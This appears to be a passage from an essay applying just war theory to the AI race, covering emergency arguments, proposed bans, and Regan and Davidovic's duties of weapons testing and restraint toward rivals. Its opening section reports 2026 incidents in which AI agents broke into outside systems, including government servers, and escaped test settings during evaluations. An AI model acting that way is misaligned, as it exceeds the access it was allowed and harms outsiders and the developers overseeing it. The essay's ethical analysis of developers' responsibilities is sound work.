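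### Tests that reached outsiders

AI developers have already affected outsiders while testing their systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic reported in October that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to Cory Alpert in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), news that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers broke in September, during the Chinese president's visit to Washington.

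These incidents did far less harm than fallout, but they raise a similar question about where to hold a test. Developers test AI partly to make it safer, and some tests may be realistic only if the system can reach the internet. A developer who relies on that argument should first have to show that an isolated copy of the relevant websites would not be realistic enough.

The incidents also complicate the principle of double effect. The agents could carry out the break-in without anyone at OpenAI intending it, so the company can describe it as an unintended effect of the test. That excuse was stronger in July than it would be now, because developers who know that their agents sometimes get out of a test can foresee that it will happen again. They therefore owe outsiders the precautions that Walzer requires of anyone who foresees harm.

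### An emergency that calls for stopping

Opponents of the race also speak of an emergency. Newsweek reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and urged a pause and a ban. His words had no legal effect, unlike Trump's declaration about energy. The two men used the term for nearly opposite policies, since Trump wanted to generate more power for new technology and Sanders wanted to stop developing the most advanced AI.

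A supporter of Sanders could use much of the reconstructed argument. The danger would be an AI that nobody controls, the chance to prevent it would end when somebody built it, and no milder measure would be enough. But a ban doesn't need Walzer's doctrine to justify it. It would restrict what companies may build, and legislatures routinely restrict dangerous products without claiming that the nation is about to perish. A ban would mainly require developers to give up a project, whereas a dangerous program exposes bystanders to a risk of death.

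A ban could still be a terrible mistake. If the first three premises are true and only one country stops, its people might lose everything the ban was supposed to protect. They would also wait longer for any medicines that advanced AI might have discovered. A legislature should weigh these serious harms, and how likely other countries are to join, as it would for any other law.

Governments could also use emergency reasoning to justify attacking a rival's program. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states that fear for their survival will threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The same fear of superintelligence could therefore lead one government to build it, a second to ban it and a third to destroy a rival's data center, so claiming an emergency does not settle which of them is right.

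### Just preparation for war

Some just war theorists ask how a state may prepare for war before any emergency exists. They call this subject *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, apply it to weapons that use AI to help select or identify targets. They think a state may develop such weapons to protect its people, but only in ways that make unjust wars and unjust killing less likely. From this they derive two duties:

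1. **Testing:** a state must rigorously test a weapon's safety and reliability before deploying it, and check that it can comply with international law.
2. **Restraint toward rivals:** a state must develop its weapons in ways that do not frighten other states into deploying theirs untested.

The first duty is demanding because AI-enabled weapons tend to be brittle and opaque. They can fail in circumstances their designers did not plan for, and operators may not notice or understand the failure. A program that recognizes tanks in one climate may not recognize them in another. Regan and Davidovic therefore want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life and to start again when an army takes it somewhere new. An army should also field a weapon gradually, as a hospital gives a new doctor more responsibility over time, and compare it with alternatives that use no AI. In *AI-Enabled Weapons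 and Just Preparation for War*, a longer version of their argument, Davidovic and Regan discuss "shadow testing", in which a system records what it would do but cannot act.

The second duty responds to the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for protection, other states feel less safe, and they arm too. The dilemma is worse when attackers have an advantage over defenders and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI may create both conditions. It could let an attacker strike at machine speed. Two identical-looking drones can also run very different software, so other states can learn little about what the drones can do from a satellite photograph.

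Regan and Davidovic advise governments not to talk about an "AI arms race" or boast of a decisive advantage. To build trust, they suggest that governments could publish their testing procedures without revealing the weapons' designs, agree on what technical terms mean, share methods for shutting down a malfunctioning system, and keep AI out of nuclear weapons. Because testing takes time and money, it can also make a promise to be careful more believable to a rival.

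Hegseth's strategy conflicts with both duties. He listed testing among the things slowing the department down, and he wrote of "the AI arms race" and of American dominance. He could reply that strong language deters enemies. Regan and Davidovic agree that a state should signal that it can defend itself, but they object to claims of overwhelming superiority, which give a rival a reason to hurry.

Just preparation covers the years in which a government can still prevent an emergency, while Walzer's doctrine is mostly about what leaders may do once they are in one. His doctrine requires leaders to look for alternatives, but it barely addresses how their own peacetime program might have frightened the rival and eliminated those alternatives. Just preparation also gives a government duties toward a rival that has done nothing wrong. Since it covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks, it applies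 more directly to most of the harm an AI program is likely to cause.

Regan and Davidovic write about states and weapons, so their two duties do not directly cover a company that releases a general-purpose model, although they note that much of the AI in weapons comes from the private sector. They also concentrate on testing before deployment, but the incidents of 2026 happened during tests and internal use, so their advice to increase a system's freedom gradually would have to start in the laboratory. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, raises a deeper worry about the focus on making weapons comply with the law. She would first ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. The answer could be yes even if an army tested every weapon thoroughly.

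The two duties can also conflict with a government's duty to protect its people. If it explains how to make AI weapons reliable, its rival's weapons may become more reliable too, and if it reveals too much about its own weapons, the rival may learn how to defeat them. Davidovic and Regan admit they have no formula for resolving this conflict and ask only that governments try in good faith to balance these duties. A government that believed all seven premises of the emergency argument would probably say that it could not risk doing so. It would then have to show that the time needed for testing would make it lose the race, and that rushing would not make its rival rush as well.
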